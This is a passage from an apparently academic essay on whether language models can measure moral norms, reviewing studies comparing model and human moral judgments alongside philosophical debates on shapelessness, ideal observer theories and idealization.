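Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness are mostly reporting what they take the shared norm to be, rather than expressing their own taste. This is plausible for belching at a job interview, but less so for praying aloud on a bus, where people may well rate what they themselves would put up with. Still, taste would have to matter a great deal to explain the whole result. For a typical person's predictions to be as accurate as GPT-4.5's, personal taste and anything else that disappears when people predict the average would have to account for over four-fifths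 of the variance in their ratings. Strimling and colleagues recommend an experiment in which both people and models predict the average, which would be a much better test of whether the models predict the norm better than people do.

The subject of the test also favored the models. Apart from fighting, people would normally call hardly any of the 37 behaviors morally wrong. Most are matters of manners, where it is easiest to believe that people's responses set the standard. If practically everyone in a country came to find belching at dinner polite, it would be polite there, but widespread approval would not make slavery right. A model that is excellent at predicting the average rating could therefore still be a poor guide to serious moral questions. The raters also all came from one country, and Strimling and colleagues think the models might do worse on the manners of culturally distant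 societies.

### Spotting moral values in other people's words

*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) tested models on a task that involves morality more directly. The task is to say which, if any, of five kinds of moral value a short text expresses: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For example, a post that urges people to stand by the troops because of their sacrifices expresses loyalty. Nearly 700 people had made over 250,000 annotations of more than 100,000 texts from Twitter, Reddit and the news.

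The annotators often disagreed, and there were no known correct answers to check them against. Earlier researchers had counted a value as present if most annotators saw it, or if at least one did. Skorski and Landowska instead estimated the probability that a value was present from which annotators saw it and how reliable they were.

Suppose that 20 percent of posts express care. Anna spots 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Ben and Carla each spot only 50 percent and wrongly flag 10 percent. Anna says that a certain post expresses care, and Ben and Carla say that it doesn't. We multiply the chance of each possibility by the chance that the three would then answer as they did:

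- The post expresses care: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.045
- It doesn't: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0324

The probability that the post expresses care is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0324), or about 58 percent. Anna's "yes" outweighs the other two answers because Ben and Carla miss so many caring posts that their "no" is weak evidence.

In practice, we don't know Anna's reliability in advance, so the method estimates everyone's reliability and the true labels together, searching for the combination that best explains all the annotations. It starts by assuming only that annotators are right more often than wrong. Roughly, someone counts as reliable if they tend to agree with other reliable annotators, so the method can't detect a bias that nearly all of them share.

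Skorski and Landowska added one language model at a time as an extra annotator and compared its estimated accuracy with the human annotators'. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators. On average, people missed 53 percent of the values estimated to be present, while the models missed 19 percent. But the models also gave more false alarms, marking a value as present in 16 percent of the texts that lacked it, compared with 10 percent for people.

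The models rank higher on balanced accuracy, but whether they make fewer errors than people depends on how common the value is. Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for texts that express the value and one for texts that don't. If 100 out of 1,000 texts express care, the average person would miss 53 of them and wrongly flag 91 others, for 144 errors. The average model would miss 19 and wrongly flag 145, for 164 errors. At these error rates, the models make fewer errors only if more than about 15 percent of texts express the value.

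Some of the rankings are also less impressive than they look. The news collection has only about 1.3 human annotations per text, so a model that labels every text strongly influences which label counts as right. This probably inflates the models' results on that collection, which were some of their best. Only six people annotated the Reddit collection, so a model could rank first there by outperforming just six people. DeepSeek and Llama ranked near the bottom at judging whether a Reddit comment had any moral content.

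Skorski and Landowska think that human annotators overlook moral content and that the models are right to find more. They gave an independent expert posts in which a model had found much more moral content than the annotators had, and the expert sided with the model in most cases. This is some evidence, but it comes from a single expert judging posts that the researchers had chosen. In one of their examples, a comment tells someone to call the police about a stolen cat. Claude listed authority among the comment's values because it appeals to the police. The annotators saw no moral language in the comment, and they may have been right to leave out authority.

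This task is closer to reading comprehension than to moral judgment, even if the models are better at it. An annotator who thinks the police are useless can still recognize that a post expresses respect for authority. A model could therefore be excellent at naming the values in other people's arguments but still predict poorly which acts people condemn.

### Dilemmas that divide people

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on actual verdicts. Its 1,618 dilemmas come from a popular Reddit forum where people describe something they did, such as refusing to pay for a brother's studies, and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each dilemma has an average of about 32 verdicts from commenters. Language models learn from a great deal of Reddit text, so the researchers had one model reword every post and kept only the few that it no longer recognized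 as coming from the forum.

Russo and colleagues asked each model for its own verdict as many times as there were human verdicts, then compared how often the model and the commenters called the act acceptable. If 60 percent of commenters and 90 percent of the model's answers call an act acceptable, the gap is 30 points. The average gap was 23 to 25 points for OpenAI's models, 29 to 33 for Anthropic's Claude models, and 22 for a mixed panel of all ten models. The models came close to the commenters when nearly all the commenters agreed. On dilemmas that split the commenters about evenly, the gap was roughly 34 points for the OpenAI models and 30 for the mixed panel. They conclude that models reproduce human judgments only when consensus is high.

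An individual person would also do badly by this measure. A commenter who always gives the same verdict on a dilemma would be 50 points off if people were evenly split, whichever verdict she gave, and usually only 10 points off if 90 percent agreed. The researchers' dilemmas are spread evenly from an even split to full agreement, so by a rough calculation, a typical commenter would have an average gap of about 33 points. The OpenAI models did better than that, and the weakest models did about as well. The models were further ahead of the typical commenter on the most divisive dilemmas than they were on average, even though their own gaps were largest there.

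Part of this lead comes from randomness. The main results use a setting that makes a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, which helps it when people are divided. With this variation turned down as far as possible, the single models had gaps of 29 to 41 points, so some were slightly better than a typical commenter and some were worse. The models may also have had a harder task, because they read a short retelling while the commenters read the whole story. These models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, seem to have been about as good as a typical commenter, a much weaker result than on manners, where models beat 96 to 100 percent of people. However, the models gave their own verdicts, and they might have done better if the researchers had asked them to predict what commenters would say.

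Models that match people's verdicts might still rely on different considerations. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons that people and models gave into 60 values, such as autonomy, honesty and child welfare. The ten values that models mentioned most made up 82 percent of their mentions, compared with 35 percent for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22 percent of the models' mentions and less than 6 percent of people's.

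The researchers then tried to make the models more varied. Before each verdict, they gave the model a few values to judge by, drawn at random according to how often commenters mention them when discussing similar topics. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divisive dilemmas. Telling the models to answer as someone of a certain age and gender had not helped in this way. The value frequencies, however, came from the same commenters whose verdicts the models had to match. Like the color formulas that researchers tested on the judgments they had fitted them to, the technique needs a test on new people and new dilemmas.

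Another response to lasting disagreement is to calibrate a separate model for each person, as the relativist recommends. Keswani and colleagues did this with the kidney choices. Models trained on one person's choices predicted that person's other choices better than a single language model trained on everyone's. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the shared model was GPT-2, which is very old, and the personal models were of a different kind. The personal models also did much worse for people whose choices wavered. For one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the people with the least stable choices than for those with the most stable, and in most tests it rose as more time passed after training.

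Some of these errors may occur because people answer inconsistently. If a woman usually favors the patient who has waited longer but picks the other one on a bad day, a model that predicts her usual answer will get that choice wrong, even though its prediction represents her view better than her choice did. To test whether personal models can outdo people in this way, researchers could ask each person the same questions over many sessions, take the answer the person gives most often, and check whether the model predicts it more reliably than the person's answer on a single day does.

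## Can a system without moral feelings learn which acts a moral concept covers?

A colorimeter can identify red surfaces without experiencing color because those surfaces have something measurable in common. Their X, Y and Z values fall in a range that people call red, so the device can identify even red surfaces that nobody has looked at. If language models have no moral feelings, then to do the same for morality, a model would have to recognize cruel or wrong acts from features of the acts, without disapproving of anything.

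Some philosophers doubt that a system without moral feelings could learn which acts a moral concept covers. They think these acts share no pattern that we can state without moral terms, a claim known as shapelessness. Cruel acts, for example, would have nothing in common except that they are cruel.

### McDowell's outsider

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts "thick" concepts, such as kind, tactful and cruel, with "thin" ones, such as right and bad. Thick concepts seem to both describe and evaluate an act. Charles Stevenson and Richard Hare thought we could separate the description from the evaluation. As *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* summarizes their view, calling an act cruel means roughly that it has certain purely descriptive qualities and that the speaker disapproves of it because of them. If so, someone who disapproved of nothing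 could still learn the descriptive part. Similarly, an atheist can learn which animals are kosher by checking whether they have split hooves and chew the cud.

Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, explains that John McDowell attacked this view with an idea from Wittgenstein. Any finite list of examples fits many different rules, so the examples alone don't tell a learner how to go on. McDowell's argument goes roughly as follows:

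1. If we could separate the two parts of "cruel", an outsider could predict which new acts a community would call cruel without any idea of why its members mind cruelty.
2. To do this, the outsider would need to find some feature that the cruel acts share and that he can recognize without that understanding.
3. There may be no such feature. Mimicking a boy's stammer, leaving a dog in a hot car and telling a dying man that his children never loved him are all cruel, but they have little else in common.
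4. The outsider would then have no way of knowing which new acts belong with the old ones.

McDowell accepts that an outsider can predict how a community uses a word without admiring what its members admire, as long as the outsider tries to make sense of their admiration. For example, an anthropologist can learn to apply an honor code that she finds repellent.

Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that anyone who thinks thick concepts can't be split has to accept shapelessness, and with it a radical holism and particularism. Holists think a feature can count against one act and in favor of another, and particularists doubt that general principles can link an act's descriptive features to a moral verdict. Shapelessness may also apply to thin concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jesse Prinz, who calls immoral acts a "hodgepodge" and asks what lying, stealing,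 polluting and insulting have in common "other than the fact that we frown on all of them".

### No pattern, or no short rule?

Most philosophers accept that two acts can't differ morally if they are alike in every other respect. In principle, then, we could list every possible cruel act in non-moral terms, though the list would be endless. But such a list wouldn't give anyone a pattern from which to learn the concept. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defines shapelessness as the claim that the acts have no natural commonality. If that is true, no pattern described in non-moral terms could replace the list.

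A weaker claim is that there is a pattern, but it is too complicated to state in a short rule. People recognize a friend's handwriting without being able to say how. Likewise, Lee and colleagues' smell model predicted how people would rate new odorants, although nobody had written down a rule for "musty". If only the weaker claim is true of cruelty, McDowell's outsider would fail with a short rule but might succeed by learning from enough examples.

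Prinz's list supports only the weaker claim that wrong acts, such as lying and polluting, may have no single feature in common. Wrongness could still depend on a few considerations, such as harm, honesty and promises, which combine in complicated ways.

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2024), which first appeared in 2000, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that the acts a moral word covers have something in common. They describe someone who learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and judges it right. When she learns that many more people died as a result, she judges it wrong again. Her judgment changes with each new fact, but not at random. Jackson, Pettit and Smith point out that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new acts, largely in agreement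 with one another. If the acts had nothing in common, the old examples would be no guide to the new ones, and this agreement would be a mystery.

One gap in this argument is that human learners have feelings. A child may learn to use "funny" by noticing what makes her laugh, and other people may agree with her because they laugh at the same things. People could likewise extend "cruel" to new acts by noticing which ones appall them, so their success doesn't show that a learner without such feelings could find the pattern. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could reply that feelings depend on details too. If a story appalls people, something in it causes that reaction, and a learner who doesn't share the reaction could in principle learn which details cause it, as color scientists learned which mixtures of light look the same.

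Tsu defends shapelessness against the related argument that concepts apply to things because of what those things are like, so all the things a concept covers must have something in common. One could answer that each act is cruel because of its own features, which need not resemble those of other cruel acts, but that makes it harder to understand how anyone learns the word "cruel".

### Are language models outsiders?

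A system that had no moral feelings but could apply moral words to new acts would close the gap in the argument from human learning. Language models seem to be such systems. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, wrote pairs of phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Other pairs concerned manners, prudence, taste and evidence. They added "is" to each phrase and measured how likely 14 fairly small models were to continue with words such as "good" or "wrong". In 94 to 97 percent of pairs, the models favored positive words over negative ones more strongly after the better phrase.

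This result doesn't refute McDowell, partly because "mocking" is a thick word, so whoever wrote the phrase had already done some of the moral sorting. Some of the study's other pairs avoid this problem. For example, two versions of a case about driving off without fastening a seatbelt differ only in whether the belt is your child's or your own. Across such cases, in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the preference for the better conduct was clearly stronger when other people were at risk. It wasn't clearly weaker in any of the 28. So the models are somewhat sensitive to neutrally worded differences, but not consistently.

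The models also learned from text by people who do have moral feelings. These people label acts as cruel, but they also describe the victim's tears, apologize, and argue about whether the teasing went too far. So the models are more like the anthropologist than like an outsider who has never wondered why anyone minds cruelty. If the models have no feelings, their success counts against the view that you need the feelings to apply the concept. McDowell didn't hold that view, and the models' success doesn't show that anyone could learn "cruel" from bare descriptions of behavior. But the colorimeter isn't a pure outsider either, since it relies on the matches that seventeen people made.

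Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, ask whether models have learned an organized set of moral concepts or only copy moral phrases ("moral mimicry"). They studied 14 models, six of them larger than any that Liga and colleagues tested. To find a direction for each of five moral values, such as care and loyalty, they averaged a model's internal activity over scenarios about that value and subtracted its average activity over other scenarios. They then gave the models Reddit posts that human readers had labeled, leaving out the labels. Activity along the care direction, for instance, tended to be higher for posts that readers had labeled as about care. Pushing a model's activity along a direction also shifted its answers in predictable ways.

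Yu and colleagues conclude that moral structure can emerge from the statistics of language alone. This is good evidence against pure mimicry, but "language alone" includes a vast record of human reactions. A stricter test would remove moral words and emotional reactions from the training text, teach the model "cruel" from a few hundred neutrally worded examples, and check whether it could apply the word correctly to new cases. Success would strongly support Jackson, Pettit and Smith. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might just be a poor learner.

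### The same verdicts for different reasons

A model can also apply a moral word to the same acts as people do but identify them by different features. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, looked for such differences in the reasons that people and models give. They selected 500 short items from ETHICS, a public collection of moral questions, with 100 from each of five areas. Three people from a pool of five judged each item, and so did seven language models. In three of the areas, the people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list, which for everyday wrongs included harm, honesty, promise-keeping and respect.

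The three strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, gave the same verdict as the majority of annotators on 88 to 89 percent of items. Their reasons matched the annotators' less well. In one item, someone is asked whether you're supposed to pay cash at a toll booth and answers, "No because I stole this car." The annotators and models all rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators classified it as irrelevant, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across all excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often, 38 percent of the time, while the models chose "morally wrong" 56 to 57 percent of the time. When people cited a moral principle in these cases, it was most often promise-keeping, which the models cited much less often.

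However, people often disagreed with each other about the reasons too:

| Reasons compared | Two people | A person and a model | Two of the strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs (overlap) | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles in cases about excuses (overlap) | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse (agreement) | 63% | 54% | 77% |
| Why someone does or doesn't deserve something (agreement) | 73% | 65% | 76% |

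Overlap is the number of principles both annotators chose, divided by the number at least one chose. If one annotator picks harm and respect and another picks harm and honesty, their overlap is 1/3. A person and a model overlapped only slightly less than two people did. The middle column includes four weaker models, so it doesn't show how well the strongest models matched people.

The clearest evidence of a difference is therefore the models' consistent preference for certain reasons, but even this is hard to interpret. An annotator who called the toll-booth excuse irrelevant presumably still thought that stealing cars is wrong. She may have taken the question to be about the logic of the excuse, while the models' answers were about the theft. The difference would then be as much in how they used the questionnaire as in what they count as wrong. There were also few annotators, all from a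 broadly Central European background.

Machidon and colleagues don't claim that a model's stated reasons caused its verdict. Researchers have to look inside the model to find the causes.

### What happens inside the models

The phrase "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" is about morality, asks for a judgment, and contains the word "morally". A component that affects how a model completes it could be responding to any of the three. Earlier studies often called such components "moral" after comparing moral phrases only with neutral ones, but that comparison can't show which of the three a component responds to.

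Liga and colleagues therefore compared pairs of phrases about morality with pairs about other kinds of norm, such as inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip. Five people who didn't know the study's purpose checked which kind of norm each pair involved, and 227 pairs passed, including 40 that weren't about anyone's conduct. The researchers then looked at attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They ran a model on the worse phrase in a pair, but replaced one head's output with the output it had produced for the better phrase. If the model's answer became more positive, that head helped produce the verdict.

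The ten heads tested in each model had seemed specifically moral in earlier comparisons with neutral phrases. When the prompt contained "morally", these heads had the same share of the total effect for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms (a ratio of 1.00), and without the word the shares were nearly the same (0.90). Without "morally", their share was also about the same for pairs about winning or losing a raffle, where nobody's conduct is being judged. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios from the ETHICS dataset by 37 to 39 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent for ten random heads. The models therefore seem to use largely the same components to judge theft, bad manners and bad luck.

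The cue word mattered much more for features, the simpler patterns that researchers often extract from a model's activity by training a second network. Many features that had seemed moral responded mainly to the word "morally". They responded to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" at 70 to 99 percent of their strength for moral phrases, and they barely responded to moral phrases that lacked the word. These features captured little of the difference between the two phrases in a pair, though, so the models may represent moral content in ways that this method missed.

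Other tests suggest that language models can identify which kind of moral norm a phrase involves. When Liga and colleagues asked what each phrase was "a matter of", the models chose the same kind of norm as the annotators 81 to 92 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But information about the kind of norm had only a small effect on the models' verdicts. In seven of the eight models tested, removing it weakened the preference for the better moral phrase by 2 to 11 percent.

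Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgment, so using the same mechanism for every kind of norm isn't necessarily a defect. The study also covers only models with up to 14 billion parameters that completed short English phrases. Machidon and colleagues tested some much stronger models, which may work differently.

### Why shortcuts fail in unfamiliar cases

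A shortcut works as long as the cue and the property occur together. Suppose a model calls an act cruel whenever the description mentions pain. In a familiar set of cases, 90 of 100 cruel acts mention pain and only 5 of 100 other acts do, so the model is right in 185 of 200 cases, or 92.5 percent. In a new set about dentists, physiotherapists and quiet humiliation, 30 of 100 cruel acts mention pain and 60 of 100 other acts do. The same model is now right in only 30 + 40 = 70 of 200 cases, or 35 percent. Similarly, the flaws in the 1931 standard observer probably did little harm until screens began to emit new mixtures of light.

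Breaking a promise usually hurts someone, so a judge who cares about promises and a judge who cares only about harm will agree about most broken promises. But suppose a man promises a dying friend that he will publish her poems, then throws them away, and nobody finds out. The judge who cares about promises will probably condemn him, while the one who cares only about harm may see nothing wrong. If a model gives promises less weight than people do, its verdicts could match theirs on hundreds of ordinary cases and differ on this one.

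Neither Machidon and colleagues nor Liga and colleagues tested whether models fail in this way. Researchers could test this by writing cases in which harm, honesty and promises conflict, and comparing the models' verdicts with those of a large panel of people. Comparing the models only with each other would be a poor substitute, because the strongest models overlapped more in their reasons than people did and may well go wrong in the same cases.

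## Can a model find the responses people would have under ideal conditions?

A large panel is a good check on whether a model predicts what people think. An instrument needs to do little more than make such predictions on Prinz's theory, which ties wrongness to what actual people disapprove of. But Firth, Lewis and Smith define what is right or valuable by what people would feel or want in better conditions than usual. On their theories, a model must do two separate things. *Removing noise* means estimating what people think on average, without the effects of bad days and personal quirks. *Idealizing* means estimating what they would think if they were improved in stated ways, for example by being fully informed, impartial and calm.

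A model can be very good at removing noise from people's answers and still be unable to predict how they would answer under ideal conditions. Suppose researchers in a slaveholding society ask people to rate how wrong slavery is, from 0 to 100, and the average answer is 10, but the same people would answer 90 if they were fully informed and impartial.

| | Answer | Distance from the average (10) | Distance from the idealized response (90) |
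|---|---|---|---|
| A typical citizen | 18 | 8 | 72 |
| A model | 12 | 2 | 78 |
| An abolitionist | 70 | 60 | 20 |

Judged against the average response, the model easily beats the citizen, and the abolitionist is one of the worst judges in the country, even though she is one of the best when judged against the idealized response. Surveying more people wouldn't help, because it would only bring the estimate closer to 10. This doesn't mean that dissenters are usually right, since someone who answers 0 because he thinks slaves have it too easy is also further from the average than the model is.

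In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) worries that people may discover that some common practice of today is a crime, although it seemed to them "a normal and harmless institution", as slavery once did. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. If he is right about any of them, a model that perfectly matches today's average opinion will be wrong about it.

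The models that closely matched Americans' average view of manners did so by removing noise, so their success is no evidence that they can find the responses people would have under ideal conditions. A language model might still be able to do this. The writings of a slaveholding society would include abolitionist pamphlets as well as planters' newspapers. A model trained on them might be able to work out which side would persuade an impartial reader, but it would be hard to tell whether its answer was right.

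### No readings to check against

Color scientists who doubt their observers can let the observers rest, change the lamp and test them again. Jaffro notes that on one view of response-dependence, people in the normal conditions for seeing color can trust appearances. But the calibration problem for morality is that nobody has ever been fully rational, or fully informed and impartial, so there are no responses from such people on which to calibrate a model.

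The obvious solution is to improve people a little, see how their judgments change and project the trend. But a trend can fit several projections. Suppose researchers teach people about some controversial practice in a series of courses, and approval falls from 80 percent to 60 and then to 50:

| Courses completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured approval | 80% | 60% | 50% | | | |
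| Projection if each fall is half the one before | 80% | 60% | 50% | 45% | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| Projection if each fall is 10 points smaller than the one before | 80% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 80% |

Both projections fit the data perfectly, but after five courses, most people disapprove in one and approve in the other. The second pattern could happen if, for example, a little information puts people off a medical procedure and a lot reassures them. Running the third course would rule out at least one of these projections, but others would fit all four measurements and still diverge later. Since no course teaches everything, the researchers can never measure how fully informed people would respond.

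Researchers can at least test a model on short extrapolations. They could show it the results for zero and one course and see whether it predicts the result for two. If it did this well on many topics, it would be reasonable to trust it somewhat beyond the data, though less the further it extrapolated.

History might provide a longer test. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1750, ask it what people of the time would think of slavery if they were better informed and less self-interested, and compare the answer with opinion today. But people today are not ideal observers either, and we consider the change in opinion an improvement partly because we share the later view. Opinion also shifts because of wars, fashions and propaganda, so a model could learn to predict those shifts without learning what people would think under ideal conditions.

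### Which of Firth's conditions can an experiment approximate?

Firth's ideal observer knows every non-moral fact, can use them all at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Experimenters can approximate each of these traits to some degree, but some are much easier to approximate than others.

Language models can give people more facts, but someone has to choose which ones. Firth avoided this choice by requiring his ideal observer to know all of them. A practical substitute is to let each side of a dispute choose half of the facts presented, although this leaves out anything that neither side wants to mention.

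People also fail to use the facts they have. Giubilini and Savulescu point out that outbreaks of bubonic plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, whereas HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, despite their higher rates of illness and death. An experimenter can show people the figures for two diseases side by side, or a film about each. But no one can vividly imagine a million deaths, let alone also imagine what a quarantine is like for everyone in it.

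Making people disinterested is easier. Giubilini and Savulescu cite evidence that racist intuitions often distort the judgments even of people committed to equality. Researchers can remove names and photographs from a case, or ask people to choose a rule before they learn how it will affect them. But they can't hide from participants that they are human when the question is about animals, or that they are alive now when it is about future generations.

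An experimenter can make people calmer by waiting a day and giving them lunch. This may matter because, according to Giubilini and Savulescu, fear of an outcome makes it seem more probable, and low blood sugar can make people aggressive. It is less clear how calm people should be. Critics of Firth complain that his theory neglects the role of emotion in morality, and a juror who feels nothing during a victim's testimony may be missing something. Firth's observer is supposed to react to acts, perhaps with a feeling of approval, so removing all emotion might remove that reaction as well as the distortion.

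Consistency is the easiest condition to approximate. Researchers can ask the same question on many days and take each person's usual answer, as they could with the choices between kidney patients. This removes random variation, but it doesn't correct moral errors that a person makes every time, as a slaveholder might when asked about slavery. It is also easy to find people who are normal in other respects, but not people who also know everything. Giubilini and Savulescu quote one critic who is certain that "nothing answers to the description" of Firth's observer.

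Even if researchers could measure the effect of each improvement separately, they might not be able to predict their combined effect. Color matches are additive, but nobody has found such a law for moral improvements. For example, the details of a crime might make angry people want a longer sentence and calm people a shorter one. The effect of information would then depend on how calm people were, so adding the separately measured effects would give the wrong answer.

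### Could a model predict what deliberation does?

Deliberation combines several of these improvements. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and survey them again. A model could try to predict how the answers change between the two surveys.

Such a test would need a comparison group, because some people change their answers within a week or so even without deliberating. Suppose approval of a policy falls from 60 to 52 percent among people who deliberate, and from 60 to 58 percent among similar people who only answer the survey twice. Deliberation then accounts for about 6 points of the 8-point drop.

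The test would also need a simple baseline for the model to beat. A model that always predicted no change from deliberation would be only 6 points off here, which could look accurate. A useful model would have to predict which opinions change, in which direction and by how much, across many topics and for results not in its training data.

Success would be good evidence that the model can predict the effects of modest improvements. But during a weekend of discussion, confident speakers may also sway the rest, and some people will change their answers to fit in. A model that predicted the second survey perfectly would also predict these effects, which no one would include in ideal conditions.

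### Three questions about the same crime

Which job a model does depends partly on the question researchers ask it. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six language models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on cases in which someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. Each type of crime came in four degrees of seriousness, with the frauds ranging from padding a travel expense by $20 to padding a travel budget by $20,000. The culprit was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. The models answered three questions about each case: is it right to report the crime, do people report it, and do you report it?

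On average, the models answered that reporting the crime was right in over 90 percent of cases, and that they would report it themselves about as often. But they answered that people report it only about half the time. When the witness's best friend had broken into a house, the model o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that people don't do it, because they feel torn between the law and their friend. The models generally predicted less reporting when the crime was minor or the culprit was close to the witness.

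The models can evidently predict how loyalty affects people's decisions, but loyalty has little effect on their own. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* calls this an inconsistency, but it is consistent to think that people ought to report a burglar and that half of them won't. Most people similarly think that cash income should be declared to the tax office and that many people won't declare it.

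None of the three answers is quite the measurement that the argument for instruments needs:

- "Do people report it?" is about behavior. The theories in question tie wrongness to what people disapprove of or would want, and someone who keeps quiet about a friend may well think that she should have spoken up.
- "Do you report it?" is about a witness who doesn't exist, since a language model has no best friend. The answer probably depends a good deal on how developers trained the model to present itself.
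- "Is it right to report it?" is closest to a moral response, but it is ambiguous. The answer might reflect what most people think is right, what they would think if they were better informed and impartial, or what the developers rewarded.

There is some evidence that training matters. The researchers also tested four versions of OLMo, an open model, which differed in size and in the final stage of training. The share of cases in which a version judged reporting to be right ranged from 58 to 99 percent, and the share in which it predicted that people would report ranged from 11 to 78 percent. One version predicted that people would report in more cases than it judged reporting to be right. These differences are too large for all four versions to be measuring the same standard accurately.

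It would be better to ask the model for the quantity one wants. The question "What percentage of adults in this country would say it is right to report this?" requires the model to remove noise, and a survey can check the answer. Adding "if they knew how burglary affects its victims, and didn't know whether the burglar was their friend" requires it to idealize, and an experiment can check that answer at least roughly. No survey or experiment can check an answer about what people would say if they knew everything.

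An impartial observer can approve of people who favor their family and friends. Someone with no children can approve of parents feeding their own children first, and Firth's observer might approve of a mother who won't turn in her son. So the models weren't necessarily idealizing when they set loyalty aside to judge what was right. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* adds that duties to relatives and friends carry more weight in some cultures, including parts of East and South Asia. The models' verdicts may therefore reflect the average view in one culture rather than the view people would have under ideal conditions.

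The study provides little evidence about whether the models predicted people's behavior correctly. Four annotators judged 80 of the cases as a check on these predictions, but they were asked whether the witness *should* report the crime. All four agreed in 61 percent of cases. The models' predictions ranked the cases similarly to the annotators' judgments but typically differed from them by 23 to 25 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that they can't say how well the models predict what real witnesses do.

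### Why idealize at all?

The philosopher David Enoch asks in *Why Idealize?* (2005) why idealized responses should set the standard, a question worth asking before anyone builds an instrument to find them. Sobel (2009) summarizes Enoch's argument in *Subjectivism and Idealization* in order to answer it.

Enoch's main example is a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to keep the battery charged, because the time doesn't depend on your watch and a weak battery could make it wrong. But suppose that your watch's reading *determined* the time. Then whatever it read would be correct, and charging the battery couldn't make it more accurate. The argument goes roughly as follows:

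1. Improving a response makes sense if the response is meant to track a fact that doesn't depend on it.
2. People who think that responses determine what is right or good deny that there is such a fact.
3. They therefore need another reason to prefer ideal responses to actual ones.
4. The usual reasons don't work.

One of these reasons is that idealizing gives more plausible answers, since if actual responses settled what is good, slavery would be acceptable in a slaveholding society. Enoch considers this ad hoc, because many theories can be adjusted to give plausible answers. Another is that people already try to learn more before they judge what is good. Enoch replies that they do so because they assume there is an independent fact to find. He compares the theorist to an atheist who defines religious duties as whatever a prophet would sense under ideal conditions. Believers trust prophets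 because they think prophets are in touch with God, and an atheist can't give that reason. Enoch concedes that his objection is weaker against theorists who openly set out to revise the ordinary idea of value.

The watch example works less well if responses determine the facts collectively. If the average of everybody's watches determined the time, you would still have a reason to fix your own, because it could differ from the average. But you would have no such reason to fix everyone's at once. So Enoch's objection counts only against idealizing, which changes the whole group's responses, and not against removing noise.

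If designers choose the ideal conditions because the resulting verdicts look right to them, they can't then use the instrument to correct their own verdicts, because they have set it up to agree with them.

Sobel defends idealizing people's desires in theories of what is good for them. A woman might long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Sobel thinks that in a sense she doesn't want this marriage, because she wants the one she falsely imagines. More information makes a desire a response to what its object is actually like. He compares idealizing to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clear the person's palate between flavors, make sure he is equally hungry each time and vary the order. They can do this without knowing which flavor will win, so they aren't rigging the result. They have to get an independent fact right,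 namely what each flavor tastes like to him, but his liking still makes one of them his favorite.

This reply explains why people should be informed and have a vivid imagination, as Lewis's theory requires, but not why they should be impartial. A slave trader might know exactly what the voyage was like for the people in the hold and still approve of the trade because it made him rich. His approval would be a response to the trade as it really was. Sobel is writing about well-being, where partiality to oneself is not a defect, but a moral theory like Firth's has to rule the trader out. Its defenders could say that approval out of self-interest isn't *moral* approval, so removing self-interest isolates the response they had in mind. This seems right, but they would need to identify moral approval without looking at whether its verdicts are correct. Enoch stood by his objection in *Idealizing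 Still Not Off the Hook*.

*Normative reasons from a naturalistic point of view*, by the philosopher Marko Jurjako, offers a different reply, using the example of color. Someone sees a BMW under orange light and is inclined to call it blue, but she realizes that the light is unusual and withholds judgment. Even if color depends on human responses, she has a good reason to want daylight, because that is where her response determines the color. Similarly, a politician's quip may seem funny only because you misheard the heckler he was answering. On this account, idealizing makes sense wherever a thing can seem to have a property without having it, whether or not the property depends on us.

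Jurjako shows that idealizing can be consistent with response-dependence, but his argument is less helpful for deciding which conditions to use. Almost everyone accepts daylight for judging color, but people disagree about how much emotion, loyalty or self-interest an ideal moral judge should have, and a designer can't determine by measurement which ideal is correct. Jurjako notes that color vision is mostly uniform among people, whereas their preferences and ways of reasoning vary more.

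### Yudkowsky's proposal to let an AI do the idealizing

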